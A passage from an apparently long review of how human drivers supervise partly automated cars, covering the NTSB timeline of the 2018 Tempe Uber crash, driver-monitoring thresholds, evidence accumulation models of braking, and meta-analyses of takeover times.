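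Neither review shows whether drivers choose good moments to look away. A two-second glance at a screen on an empty motorway adds little risk, and people may switch on the automation mainly where driving is easy. Judging complacency would require comparing how often drivers look at the road with how often they need to, as in the laboratory. The record of one crash covers both in unusual detail.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

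Shortly before 10 p.m., a Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline in fractions of a second, based on the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

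| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Drives at 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software finds an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to go round it | Looking down |
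| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1.0 | Still holding off | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Turns the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Two design decisions made the software depend on the operator. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber had also built in the one-second pause before hard braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. The operator was supposed to handle the rest, but the software did not alert her when an emergency began.

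For practical purposes, this was a silent failure. Her takeover time, measured from the alert, was 0.18 seconds, which is faster than anyone can hear a sound and decide to steer. She had looked up 0.8 seconds before the alert sounded.

*Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death* reports that investigators concluded an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and avoid her. The car's speed and the grip of the road make that plausible. Police estimated that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g there, enough to stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, so an operator watching the road then could have taken more than two and a half seconds to start braking and still stopped short. Two seconds before impact, the operator would have had about 0.8 seconds to start braking.

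The car did not need to stop completely to avoid Herzberg, either. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving, on 20 variations of Herzberg's path. In 17 of them, braking that began 1.4 seconds before impact slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

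NTSB investigators found that the operator spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down at the bottom of the centre console. She told them that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and the tablet recorded no input from her in the last 19 minutes. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road as the crash but one lap earlier. In the final three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for three seconds or more.

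About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was disengaging. The operator took control three seconds later, logged the event as her instructions required, and switched the automation back on. She responded quickly to the alarm, but her own checking of the road had lapsed.

Her experience gave her little reason to expect trouble. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. But the software was experimental, everyone involved expected it to fail sometimes, and a missed failure could kill someone. In the formula above, *d* is enormous, and 73 uneventful laps are too few to justify looking away for a third of the drive. The NTSB called her prolonged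 distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also put much of the responsibility on Uber. The company had originally sent out two people in each car, then removed the second. The tablet had made monitoring simpler, but the remaining operator had more to do and nobody beside her to notice where she was looking. A camera filmed her face on every drive, but Uber rarely reviewed the video. It had never reprimanded her, and in late 2017 it rewarded her performance, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the NTSB chairman, Robert Sumwalt, calling the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at an organisation that had not put safety first.

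### Watching the person who watches

Driver monitoring is meant to detect inattention while there is still time to correct it. Cars mainly do this with a sensor in the steering column or a camera. The sensor measures torque, the slight twisting force of a hand on the wheel, and if it detects none for a while, the car prompts the driver to hold the wheel. The camera estimates which way the driver's head and eyes are pointing, usually using infrared light so that it works at night. If the driver looks away from the road for longer than a set limit, the car sounds a warning, and it may slow down or switch the automation off if the driver ignores the warning.

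Steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of attention. The sensor will register the hand of a driver who is watching a film, and it can trigger a warning for a driver who is watching the road carefully with a light grip. Uber instructed its operators to hover their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, so a torque check would have flagged an operator who followed that instruction.

A camera measures something closer to what matters, but its effect depends heavily on how long it waits. The last look down in Tempe lasted about five seconds, from six seconds before impact to one second before. Suppose that a camera had sounded a warning after a fixed time, and that the operator had then braked as hard as the police estimate allows:

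| Warning after | Seconds before impact | Time left to look up, see the danger and brake to a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 | about 2.7 s |
| 3 s | 3 | about 1.7 s |
| 5 s | 1 | none |

Liang and colleagues give an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds for the literature, so an average driver would have enough time to stop only with the shortest limit, and then just enough. A three-second limit could still have helped, because the car needed to slow only a little for Herzberg to get clear. With a five-second limit, the alarm would have sounded as the operator was looking up anyway.

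With a three-second limit, the camera would have sounded seven times in the last three minutes of that drive, including once for the final look, and a two-second limit would have triggered it at least as often. Drivers who get warnings that frequently may learn to glance up just long enough to stop them, then go back to the screen. Sixteen of the 23 looks were shorter than three seconds, so a system with a three-second limit that timed each glance separately would have missed most of them. It would also need to add up the time spent looking away from the road.

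The seven warnings would probably have mattered more as a record than as alarms, because a manager could easily have identified someone who got them for several shifts in a row, long before the night of the crash. Uber already had the video that showed the problem, but nobody's job was to look at it. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched on while its own software was driving. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the live monitoring only begin to address the failures of oversight. It recommended that the federal road safety regulator require companies to submit safety assessments before such tests, and that it check them for adequate monitoring of the operator.

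Those recommendations rest on an inquiry into one crash, which can show that monitoring was missing but not how many crashes monitoring would prevent. Even a perfect gaze camera detects only where a driver's eyes are pointing, and some drivers look straight at a hazard and do nothing about it.

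## Intervening when no alarm sounds

Drivers can look straight at a hazard and still not act. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo Cars had people supervise a partly automated car on a test track while it followed another car almost faultlessly for 30 minutes. The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers who faced this situation, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

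*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), a second analysis of the same drivers, describes the usual remedies the researchers had already tried. Sixteen drivers read instructions about the system's limits, and the other 60 had classroom training. The researchers gave objects in the lane as an example of something drivers would have to handle. Anyone who looked away for long got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but drivers with the hands-on rule crashed about as often as drivers without it.

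Drivers had little time to act. The car was travelling at up to 70 km/h, and the object came back into view about 60 m ahead. (Drivers could also have seen it for about three seconds earlier on, before the car in front hid it.) Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes about 24 m, which left drivers roughly 1.9 seconds to start braking, or 1.3 seconds from when the object was fully visible, about half a second later. They could also steer around it. Pipkorn and colleagues used video and vehicle signals to time each driver's first sign of surprise, first touch of the wheel, steering and braking. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some never put their hands on the wheel.

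Victor and colleagues suggest that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. Of those who crashed, 95% later reported that they had expected the car to act, and only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. However, drivers who had just crashed had a reason to remember trusting the car. Their behaviour earlier in the drive is less open to this doubt. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of 54 of the participants and linked crashing to three behaviours: watching the road ahead too little, staring fixedly at the centre of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed had watched the road too little. Many of the drivers who were looking at the object just before the crash had therefore been supervising the car poorly for some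 time.

### When did the failure begin?

Researchers can time a driver's reaction from a takeover request, but a silent failure often has no clear moment to time from. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes a Level 2 car that, in December 2022, drove into a construction zone on a straight, well-lit urban expressway. The zone had cones, signs and an engineering vehicle with its tail lights on. The car braked and steered only as it reached the zone, hit the back of the engineering vehicle, and never warned the driver. The failure could have begun when the car's sensors should have picked up the cones, when a careful driver would have started to slow down, or when stopping became impossible. These moments may be seconds apart, and choosing a different one changes the driver's measured reaction time by the same amount.

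Timing from the moment the automation switches off doesn't solve the problem, because the driver often switches it off. Wang and Zhou (2026) analyzed a large set of recordings from real roads in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* and found that drivers had begun to intervene before the system disengaged in 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering.

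In a simulator, researchers can choose the moment themselves, but response times still depend heavily on what happens next. *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019) compiled five earlier experiments in which a vehicle ahead braked without warning while people drove manually. Average response times, measured from when the vehicle ahead started to brake, ranged from 1.04 to 3.32 seconds. In the experiment with the shortest average, drivers were only 1.3 seconds behind a car already going about 30 km/h slower. In the one with the longest, truck drivers were five seconds behind. The truck drivers probably did not have slower reflexes, since a vehicle's braking is barely visible at first from that far back.

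### How evidence builds up to a decision

As a car closes on the vehicle ahead, the driver can see that vehicle getting bigger. Researchers call this looming and usually measure it as the closing speed divided by the distance, the inverse of time to collision. When a car closes on a lorry 50 m ahead at 10 m/s, looming is 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 per second, so the lorry's image is growing by about 20% a second.

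The simplest theory of how drivers use this cue is that they brake once looming passes a fixed threshold. Evidence accumulation models replace the threshold with a running total. The driver keeps adding up evidence, some of which is noise, and acts when the total reaches a boundary. The review by Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, gives the standard equation:

dD = v dt + σ dW

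Here D is the evidence so far and dD is the change in it over a very short time dt. The drift, v, is the average speed at which evidence comes in. The last term is noise, where dW is a random nudge up or down and σ sets the size of the nudges. When only one action is possible, such as braking, the model has one boundary and predicts when the person will act. Researchers may also add a fixed time for taking in the scene and moving a foot.

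In the version that Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used, the drift comes from looming:

dA = (kε − m) dt + σ dW, and the driver brakes when A reaches 1.

ε is the difference between the looming that the driver sees and the looming that the driver expected. k is the gain, or how much each bit of unexpected looming counts, and m stands for all the other evidence for or against braking. When they fitted the model to people driving with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed and ignores the traffic ahead, they got k = 4.8, m = 0.025 and σ = 0.16.

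With these values it is possible to work out what a weak cue does. If the drift v is steady and the boundary is 1, the average time to reach it is 1/v, and the standard deviation is σ/v^1.5. For someone who expects no looming:

| Looming, held steady | Time to collision | Average time to act | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 per second | 5 s | 1.1 s | 0.18 s |
| 0.10 per second | 10 s | 2.2 s | 0.52 s |
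| 0.05 per second | 20 s | 4.7 s | 1.6 s |

Cutting looming to a quarter makes the average response about four times later and the spread nine times wider. The average rises because the total climbs more slowly. The spread rises faster because noise has more time to move the total, and each push shifts the crossing point more when the climb is shallow. In a real approach, looming grows as the gap closes, which cuts off the longest delays, so response times would vary less on the road than in the table. A failure that is hard to see would still produce responses that are both later and harder to predict.

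McDonald and colleagues reviewed models of takeovers in 2019 and, as Wang and Zhou summarise them, judged evidence accumulation the most promising account. They also thought that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. Bontje and colleagues have since reviewed 28 publications on traffic decisions, from braking to crossing the road on foot. Several comparisons in their review favour accumulation over fixed delays or thresholds. In one, accumulation models predicted brake times better than looming thresholds did, but a statistical regression did better still. In another, on pedestrians, a threshold model matched the data in more conditions. Most of the publications did not include a test of the model on new data, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review. Bontje and colleagues also left out takeovers from automation, so their review supports accumulation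 models in general but offers little evidence about people supervising automation.

A model fitted real crashes and near-crashes better when it assumed that evidence from looming kept accumulating, at a reduced rate, while the driver's eyes were off the road. A supervising driver who looks back from a screen may therefore already have some of the evidence needed to brake, though less than if they had been watching the road.

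### What the driver expects the car to do

Drivers who supervise automation have a further difficulty, because some looming is normal. Adaptive cruise control lets the gap to the vehicle ahead shrink a little before it slows the car, so at first a failed system looks much like one that is about to brake.

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues modeled this. In their looming prediction model, the driver subtracts the looming that a working system would have produced and accumulates only the rest. The rival lower gain model draws on vigilance research, which finds that watching a machine makes people less alert. The same looming therefore has less effect, which the model represents with a smaller k. Both models predict that drivers will brake later when adaptive cruise control fails than when they have only ordinary cruise control.

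To test this, 49 drivers followed a white van at 100 km/h in a moving-base simulator, staying 2.5 seconds behind it. They drove first with ordinary cruise control, braking for the van themselves, and then with adaptive cruise control, which braked for them. The van slowed down six times in each drive. The third and sixth times in the second drive, the van braked at 3, 3.5 or 4 m/s², and the adaptive system did not brake or sound an alarm.

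Drivers braked later with the failed system than with ordinary cruise control, and the difference was very large relative to the variation in the data. They braked sooner when the van braked harder. They were also slower to brake at the first failure than at the second, while repetition made no significant difference with ordinary cruise control. Apparently one failure changed what they expected. In a questionnaire afterwards, 27 of the 49 wrote that they realised something was wrong because the car did not brake as they expected, and 12 because they were getting too close. Nine had not noticed any failure.

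Every driver did the two drives in the same order, so the effect of the automation can't be separated from the effect of time spent in the simulator. Practice would tend to make reactions faster in the second drive, so the real delay would be larger than the measured one. Tiredness would do the opposite.

The experiment did not settle which model is right. Both models at first predicted that people would brake later than they did, perhaps because the researchers had set them up using surprising events, whereas these drivers had seen the van brake many times. After refitting, the lower gain model had k = 1.6, a third of its value with ordinary cruise control, and fitted better on a measure that penalises extra parameters. It also came closer to the wide spread of brake times. But it predicted a noticeably shorter delay when the van braked harder, and the data showed only a weak, non-significant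 trend in that direction. The looming prediction model needed no refitting for the failures, and it is more consistent with what most drivers wrote.

With a gain of k = 4.8, a driver closing at 10 m/s on a lorry 50 m ahead would start braking after about one second, when the gap was 40 m. With k = 1.6, the driver would start after about 2.4 seconds, at 26 m. That is still enough room to brake gently, but on the test track the same delay would have used up all the time the drivers had.

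Keeping drivers alert should help if they brake late because they are less alert, but not if they are waiting for the car to brake. The test-track crashes fit the second explanation better, since reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and many still waited.

In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), most people driving manually responded before hazards had fully developed. People supervising a hands-off Level 2 system made their first relevant manoeuvre later, with less time to collision.

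### Milder failures, later takeovers

When automated braking fails, the driver can see the vehicle ahead, but when automated steering fails, the car's own drift may be the only visible sign. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) is the most systematic study of this. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, sat in a fixed simulator while a car steered itself round a bend at 8 m/s (29 km/h). A few seconds into every 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error. The driver had to keep the car on the road and took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

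The size of the error varied across 28 conditions. Mole and colleagues described each by how long the car would have taken to leave the lane if nobody did anything. At the sharpest this was 2.23 seconds. In the mildest cases the car would still have been in its lane when the trial ended. They then fitted a regression, from which the average takeover time for a given failure follows directly:

| Time until the car would leave the lane | Average takeover time | Time left at takeover | Typical variation from trial to trial |
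|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 0.2 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 0.4 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 0.7 s |

For every extra second that a failure allowed, drivers took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond. They neither reacted after a fixed delay nor waited until the car was a fixed distance from the edge. This is what accumulation predicts, since a small error has to build up for longer. It also shows how misleading a bare reaction time can be. Going by speed, drivers did best in the most dangerous failures, where they had the least time left. (The figures for the mildest failures depend more on the regression, because in about 14% of all trials the driver had not taken over when the trial ended.)

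Choosing supervisors who react quickly would remove only part of the unpredictability. Mole and colleagues attribute about 61% of the variation to the same driver responding differently from one trial to the next, and about 35% to differences between drivers. These shares are approximate because only 19 drivers remained in the analysis.

In half of the trials, the drivers also listened to a stream of spoken letters and pressed a button when they heard a target letter. In those trials they took over with about 0.1 seconds less to spare, and their timing was about 10% more variable. These small differences matter because they make the slowest responses, which are the ones that put a car off the road, more common. In simulations based on the fitted model, with failures that left drivers two seconds to take over, 1.3% of takeovers came too late without the letter task and 4.4% with it.

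Mole and colleagues regard these rates as a best case. Drivers faced no traffic, were looking ahead, and knew throughout 192 trials that the steering would fail. This is very different from a single failure after half an hour of correct steering. The lack of motion and engine noise may have slowed them a little. Earlier research on planned takeovers suggests that people who don't expect one respond about a second later than people who have experienced one before. When Mole and colleagues added a second to the response times in their model, the car left its lane in more than 75% of failures in two realistic cases, a rural bend at 60 mph and a gentler motorway bend at 70 mph. Both cases are far faster than the 29 km/h tested, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. The steep increase is more believable, because at those speeds a car that stops turning leaves its lane in 1.6 to 2.7 seconds.

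Other experiments had similar results. Louw and colleagues tested automation failures that came with a symbol on the display but no sound. Drivers' responses were slower and more variable on straight roads than on curves, where the error quickly becomes obvious. Mole and colleagues report that drivers in that study were also slower and left their lane more often when busy with another task that used their eyes and hands.

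In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), 32 people supervised a Level 2 system that reached its limit in a bend. Their steering reaction times were 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, not much longer than the 1.1 seconds for Mole's sharpest failures, yet all of them entered the oncoming lane. They spent part of that time getting their hands back on the wheel, whereas Mole's drivers kept their hands on it throughout. In a second test the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it with the accelerator. Half of the group had received information like that in a car manual. The researchers did the study because courts have to decide what a reasonable driver could have done, and they concluded that the usual assumptions about drivers' reactions should be re-examined.

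### Why test drivers look so fast

The figures for professional test drivers look excellent next to these results. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. An unweighted average of the four figures would be at least 1.40 seconds, so theirs must give more weight to manufacturers with more cases, and most of the takeovers evidently came from companies with short times.

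The event that starts the timing matters more than the average reaction time. A car can log the start of a failure only if it detects the failure, in which case it can also alert the driver. Times from such logs therefore very probably start from an alert or from the moment the system disengaged. They leave out the time a driver needs to notice a silent failure, which is most of what the experiments above measured. Timed this way, the operator in the Tempe crash reacted in 0.18 seconds, which would be among the fastest times.

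Drivers who detect trouble before the system does further shorten the average reaction times. Wang and Zhou found that drivers who take over by braking or steering have often started doing so before the system disengages. Their reaction time measured from disengagement is close to zero or even negative, although they may have spent several seconds deciding to act.

Test drivers also have the advantages of being at work and expecting the car to fail, and, like Uber's operators, they may have to keep their hands and feet close to the controls. Companies may also stop timing at different points, with some perhaps counting a touch of the wheel or a button press. Such differences would explain an almost fourfold gap between manufacturers more easily than differences in reflexes, although the companies may also have tested on different roads.

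Liang and colleagues compare the 1.14 seconds with the 2.72-second average in the literature and warn that times from real cars can differ substantially from times in simulators. The warning is fair, but the two sets of times differ in much more than the vehicle. Many people in simulator studies are ordinary drivers who are reading or on the phone when the request comes. The test drivers' times show that a prepared person can take control in about a second once prompted. They don't measure how long the same person would take to notice a failure unprompted, and the 1,143 cases would not include a failure that the driver never noticed and that did no harm.

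## How quickly drivers respond to a takeover request

An alarm alerts the driver to the failure, but the driver still has to look up, get ready to steer or brake, work out what is happening and act. Researchers have timed these steps many times, mostly with people in driving simulators who were reading, typing or watching something when the alarm came.

### Which steps are fast and which vary

Drivers look up and reach for the wheel quickly, most at a similar speed. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) had people type messages and search the internet on a screen in the centre console while a simulated car drove itself at up to 130 km/h. They analysed data from 89 drivers. After two easy takeovers with 12 seconds to spare, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a broken-down vehicle. The system sounded an alarm and braked gently, which left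 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before a collision. Other traffic blocked the next lane, so drivers had to brake.

On average, drivers first looked at the road 0.69 seconds after the alarm (SD 0.20) and first touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds (SD 0.45).

The researchers also recorded where people looked during the minute before the alarm and grouped them by how well they had monitored the road. The 20 worst monitors looked up about once, and their longest look away averaged 44 seconds. The 33 best looked up about 12 times, and their longest look away averaged under 9 seconds. After the alarm, the groups did not differ significantly in how soon they looked at the road or touched the wheel, but the worst monitors took 2.31 seconds to press the brake, compared with 1.63 for the best. Nine of the 20 worst monitors crashed, compared with five of the 33 best. Nearly all the crashes in the study were with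 cars in the next lane, so these drivers had apparently steered into an occupied lane.

Zeeb and colleagues explain this with a model in which the driver's hands and feet return to the controls almost by reflex while the driver takes in the scene and decides what to do. In their model, the slower of these two processes sets the takeover time. Suppose the hands and feet are ready after 1.1 seconds and the driver has decided what to do after 1.6. Delaying the hands by 0.3 seconds would not change the takeover time, because the decision would still finish last. Delaying them by a full second would make the driver act half a second later, because the hands would not be ready until 2.1 seconds.

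What drivers have in their hands may explain a disagreement in the research. Zeeb and colleagues concluded that thinking, not movement, determines takeover time. Zhang and colleagues found in an experiment that moving the arms from a secondary task back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and understanding the request, especially when the arms had far to go. Zeeb's drivers operated their screen with a knob on the console, which they could let go of, but people holding a tablet in both hands have to put it down first.

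Drivers make even their first movements sooner when they have less time to take over, so these movements are not pure reflex. Gold and Bengler (2014), as cited by Zeeb and colleagues, found that drivers with 7 seconds to take over looked up after 0.9 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.8 seconds. Drivers with 5 seconds did so after 0.7 and 1.5 seconds. Expecting an event seems to speed up mostly the mental steps of a response. In a study of manual driving by Ruscio and colleagues, drivers who expected an event perceived and understood a warning sooner, but moved their foot to the brake no faster.

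Zeeb's braking times also leave out nine drivers who did not brake. Takeover studies often exclude drivers who don't respond, which makes average performance look better than it was.

### What 129 studies add up to

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds quoted earlier comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

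These are group averages, so they give little direct information about individual drivers. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds around the 2.72-second mean measures variation among the 520 conditions rather than among drivers. It therefore includes differences between situations, such as an emergency stop and a leisurely handover on an empty road.

Zhang and colleagues first looked at studies that had compared two conditions directly, and averaged the differences:

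| Comparison within the same study | Change in average takeover time | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Longer against shorter time budget | +1.35 s | Yes |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | Yes |
| Second takeover against first | −1.00 s | Yes |
| Takeover request against none | −0.58 s | Yes |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s | Yes |
| Sound against a symbol only | −1.41 s | Too few studies |
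| Vibration against a symbol only | −1.41 s | Too few studies |
| Eyes closed against alert with no task | +1.19 s | Too few studies |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Too few studies |
| Other traffic against none | +0.49 s | Too few studies |

Each of the last five rows is based on five or fewer studies, too few for the researchers' test to find a significant effect. If there were no real effect, five studies would still all show a difference in the same direction 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), above the usual 5% limit. The effects may be real, but their sizes are uncertain.

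They then fitted a model to all 520 averages. It starts from 2.15 seconds for a common kind of experiment, with a Level 3 car, an audible alarm, a visual task that leaves the hands free, an urgent situation and no other road users to consider. The model multiplies that time by a factor for each change to the situation: 1.26 for a handheld device, 1.20 for other road users, and 1.59 for low instead of high urgency. A driver holding a phone in traffic when urgency is low would take about 2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 × 1.59 = 5.2 seconds.

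In the model, using a handheld device delays the response by 0.56 seconds in the urgent case, less than half the 1.33 seconds found in direct comparisons. Direct comparisons are better evidence of cause because everything else stays the same, but there are fewer of them. The device clearly slows drivers down, by somewhere between about 0.5 and 1.3 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues' pooling has other weaknesses. It gave each study equal weight regardless of size, and counted braking, steering or a button press as the end of the takeover. Only five of the studies used real cars, and people may respond more slowly in simulators because they can't get hurt. The direction of an effect probably carries over to the road better than the number of seconds does.

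### Symbols, sounds and vibrations

A driver who is reading may not see a symbol on a display. A sound can alert drivers wherever they are looking, and a vibrating seat can alert them even when they are watching a film with the volume up.

The 1.41 seconds in the table is probably too large to expect in general. In the model of all 520 averages, an audible alarm saves about 0.5 seconds and adding vibration to it saves another 0.35. Yoon and colleagues tested every combination in one experiment in 2019, and Liang and colleagues list the average takeover times:

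| Request | On the phone | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol only | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration only | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound only | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| Symbol and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Symbol and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Drivers responded about 0.4 to 0.5 seconds faster to any two signals together than to a symbol alone, and adding a third signal gave no further improvement. The standard deviation in each condition was around one second, so response times varied much more between drivers than between alarms.

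Average takeover times may make symbols seem more effective than they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that reported averages omit people who did not react, which would include any driver who never saw the symbol. They also found that signals showing where the hazard is do not make drivers react faster, although such signals might help them choose the right response. They recommend putting less effort into inventing new alarms and more into making sure that drivers are prepared to take over.

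### What the driver is doing

Holding a device delays takeover more than looking at or thinking about another task does. In the pooled studies, a visual task without a handheld device added only 0.29 seconds, and listening tasks and mentally demanding ones had no significant effect on average takeover time. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices at all where they may have to take over urgently, and suggest a mounted or head-up display as a safer option for other activities.

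A newer meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), sorted tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and tasks that occupied the hands as well lengthened it more. That agrees with the earlier result, although the two reviews are not independent if they share experiments. The newer review also tested other factors that might explain why the effect varies between studies, but most were not significant.

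Talking on the phone seems to have little effect on how quickly drivers take over. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, a phone conversation changed the average takeover time by less than 0.4 seconds in every comparison, and in one case drivers on the phone were slightly faster. Traffic had a larger effect. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic (up to 10 vehicles per kilometre in each lane) and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic (20 or more). Drivers in dense traffic have to check whether the next lane is free before choosing between braking and steering.

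In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* by Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), drivers either watched videos and answered questions about them, or read news and sent messages. Pupil sizes and eye movements in the five seconds before the request differed between the two activities, but takeover reaction times did not differ significantly. Every group had a task, so the experiment cannot show whether both activities slowed drivers equally or neither did. The researchers measured reaction time to when drivers pressed a "takeover" button, not to when they first steered or braked.

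Wan and colleagues also trained a program to predict from eye movements and other data how fast a driver would respond, and it was right 82% of the time. If that holds up, a car could give a slow driver more notice. But they set aside only a fifth of 108 trials for the final test, so the 82% probably means 18 right out of 22. They seem to have split the trials at random, so the program may have been tested on drivers whose other trials were used to train it. They also dropped 15 of their 42 participants, partly because of incomplete eye recordings, and a system in a real car would have the same gaps in its data.

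### Drivers who are in no hurry

Urgency is associated with larger differences in takeover time than almost any other factor in the pooled data. Takeover time averaged 2.25 seconds under high urgency, where a collision was at most 8 seconds away or drivers were told to react as fast as possible. It averaged 3.03 seconds under medium urgency and 3.95 seconds under low urgency, where no collision was foreseeable or drivers had at least 15 seconds to respond.

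Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time to take over. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Summala's research on manual braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. The slowest condition in the collection, with an average of 19.79 seconds, gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers were using the time they had been offered, so their average doesn't show how fast they could have responded.

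This may also be why age has no consistent effect. Older people are slower in simple reaction tests, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in takeover time in the six studies that compared age groups directly, even between groups in their twenties and around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over promptly when they don't strictly have to. However, Li and colleagues, also in Liang and colleagues' tables, found that older people who were reading took 4.33 seconds in a low-urgency situation, compared with 3.61 seconds for younger people.

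Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent takeovers, such as those before leaving a motorway. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives the details. Twenty-six people aged 20 to 52 sat in a stationary Jaguar while a simulated motorway went by at 70 mph (113 km/h). In one drive they watched the road, and in another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds a symbol appeared and a recorded voice asked them to resume control or switch the automation back on. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt it was safe.

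| | Watching the road | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1.98 s | 3.18 s |
| Median | 4.57 s | 6.06 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 20.99 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the median takeover time and made the times more variable. But the slowest takeover, at nearly 26 seconds, came in the drive where people had no other task. That driver may have been waiting for a gap in traffic or for the road to straighten, as the instructions allowed. Surprise can't explain the delay, because these drivers got a request about every minute and knew what it meant.

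The range therefore partly reflects when drivers chose to take over, and it doesn't show that some drivers need 26 seconds. The car can make little use of this distinction, because after 15 seconds without any input, a steering-column sensor gives much the same reading for a driver who is waiting for a good moment as for one who hasn't heard the alarm.

In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton asks designers to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the mean or median. He and Eriksson also warn against using studies of emergencies to decide how much notice to give drivers in routine handovers. Most of the studies they reviewed covered emergencies, and the median takeover time across all the studies was 2.47 seconds, a little over half of what their own undistracted drivers took.

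### Drowsy and sleeping drivers

Level 3 drivers are supposed to stay awake so they can respond to a takeover request, but a person with nothing to do in a quiet car may fall asleep anyway.

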